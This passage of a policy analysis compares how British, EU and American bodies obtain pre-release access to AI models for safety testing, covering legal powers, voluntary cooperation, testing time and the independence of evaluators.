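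AISI operates under the system with the least legal force, yet it has produced some of the most detailed public evidence. Its budget, specialists and ready-made ranges probably explain more of this than any rule does. The EU could demand access to a model and still learn little if it lacked a suitable test or the staff to run one.

Voluntary cooperation is less reliable when a test result could cost the developer money. A company can refuse access, delay it or offer a version with safeguards that hide the model's underlying ability. British officials could complain publicly but could not impose a fine. The Commission's power to demand access is most useful in these cases, even if rarely used, because a company that expects a formal demand has more reason to cooperate from the start.

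The American framework has an advantage over the EU's in providing time for testing, because it aims to give officials and selected defenders access to a model before everyone else. However, none of the three systems publicly guarantees evaluators a minimum period, so a developer in a hurry could leave them too little time to repeat runs or read transcripts.

None of the testing bodies is fully independent of its government. The Commission's dual role gives it a reason to find problems that justify its powers, while American officials may want to protect an industry they promote. CAISI is also tasked with resisting foreign regulation, which could make its findings about American companies less convincing to EU officials. Published methods and outside checks would help in both the United States and the European Union.

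The American system could also affect what allies can test. Conner asks whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it did not stop OpenAI from letting AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. If Washington restricted access to covered models, Britain would have no legal way to obtain them before release. The Commission could demand access once a model was on sale in the EU, but by then European defenders would have lost the time that early testing is supposed to give them.
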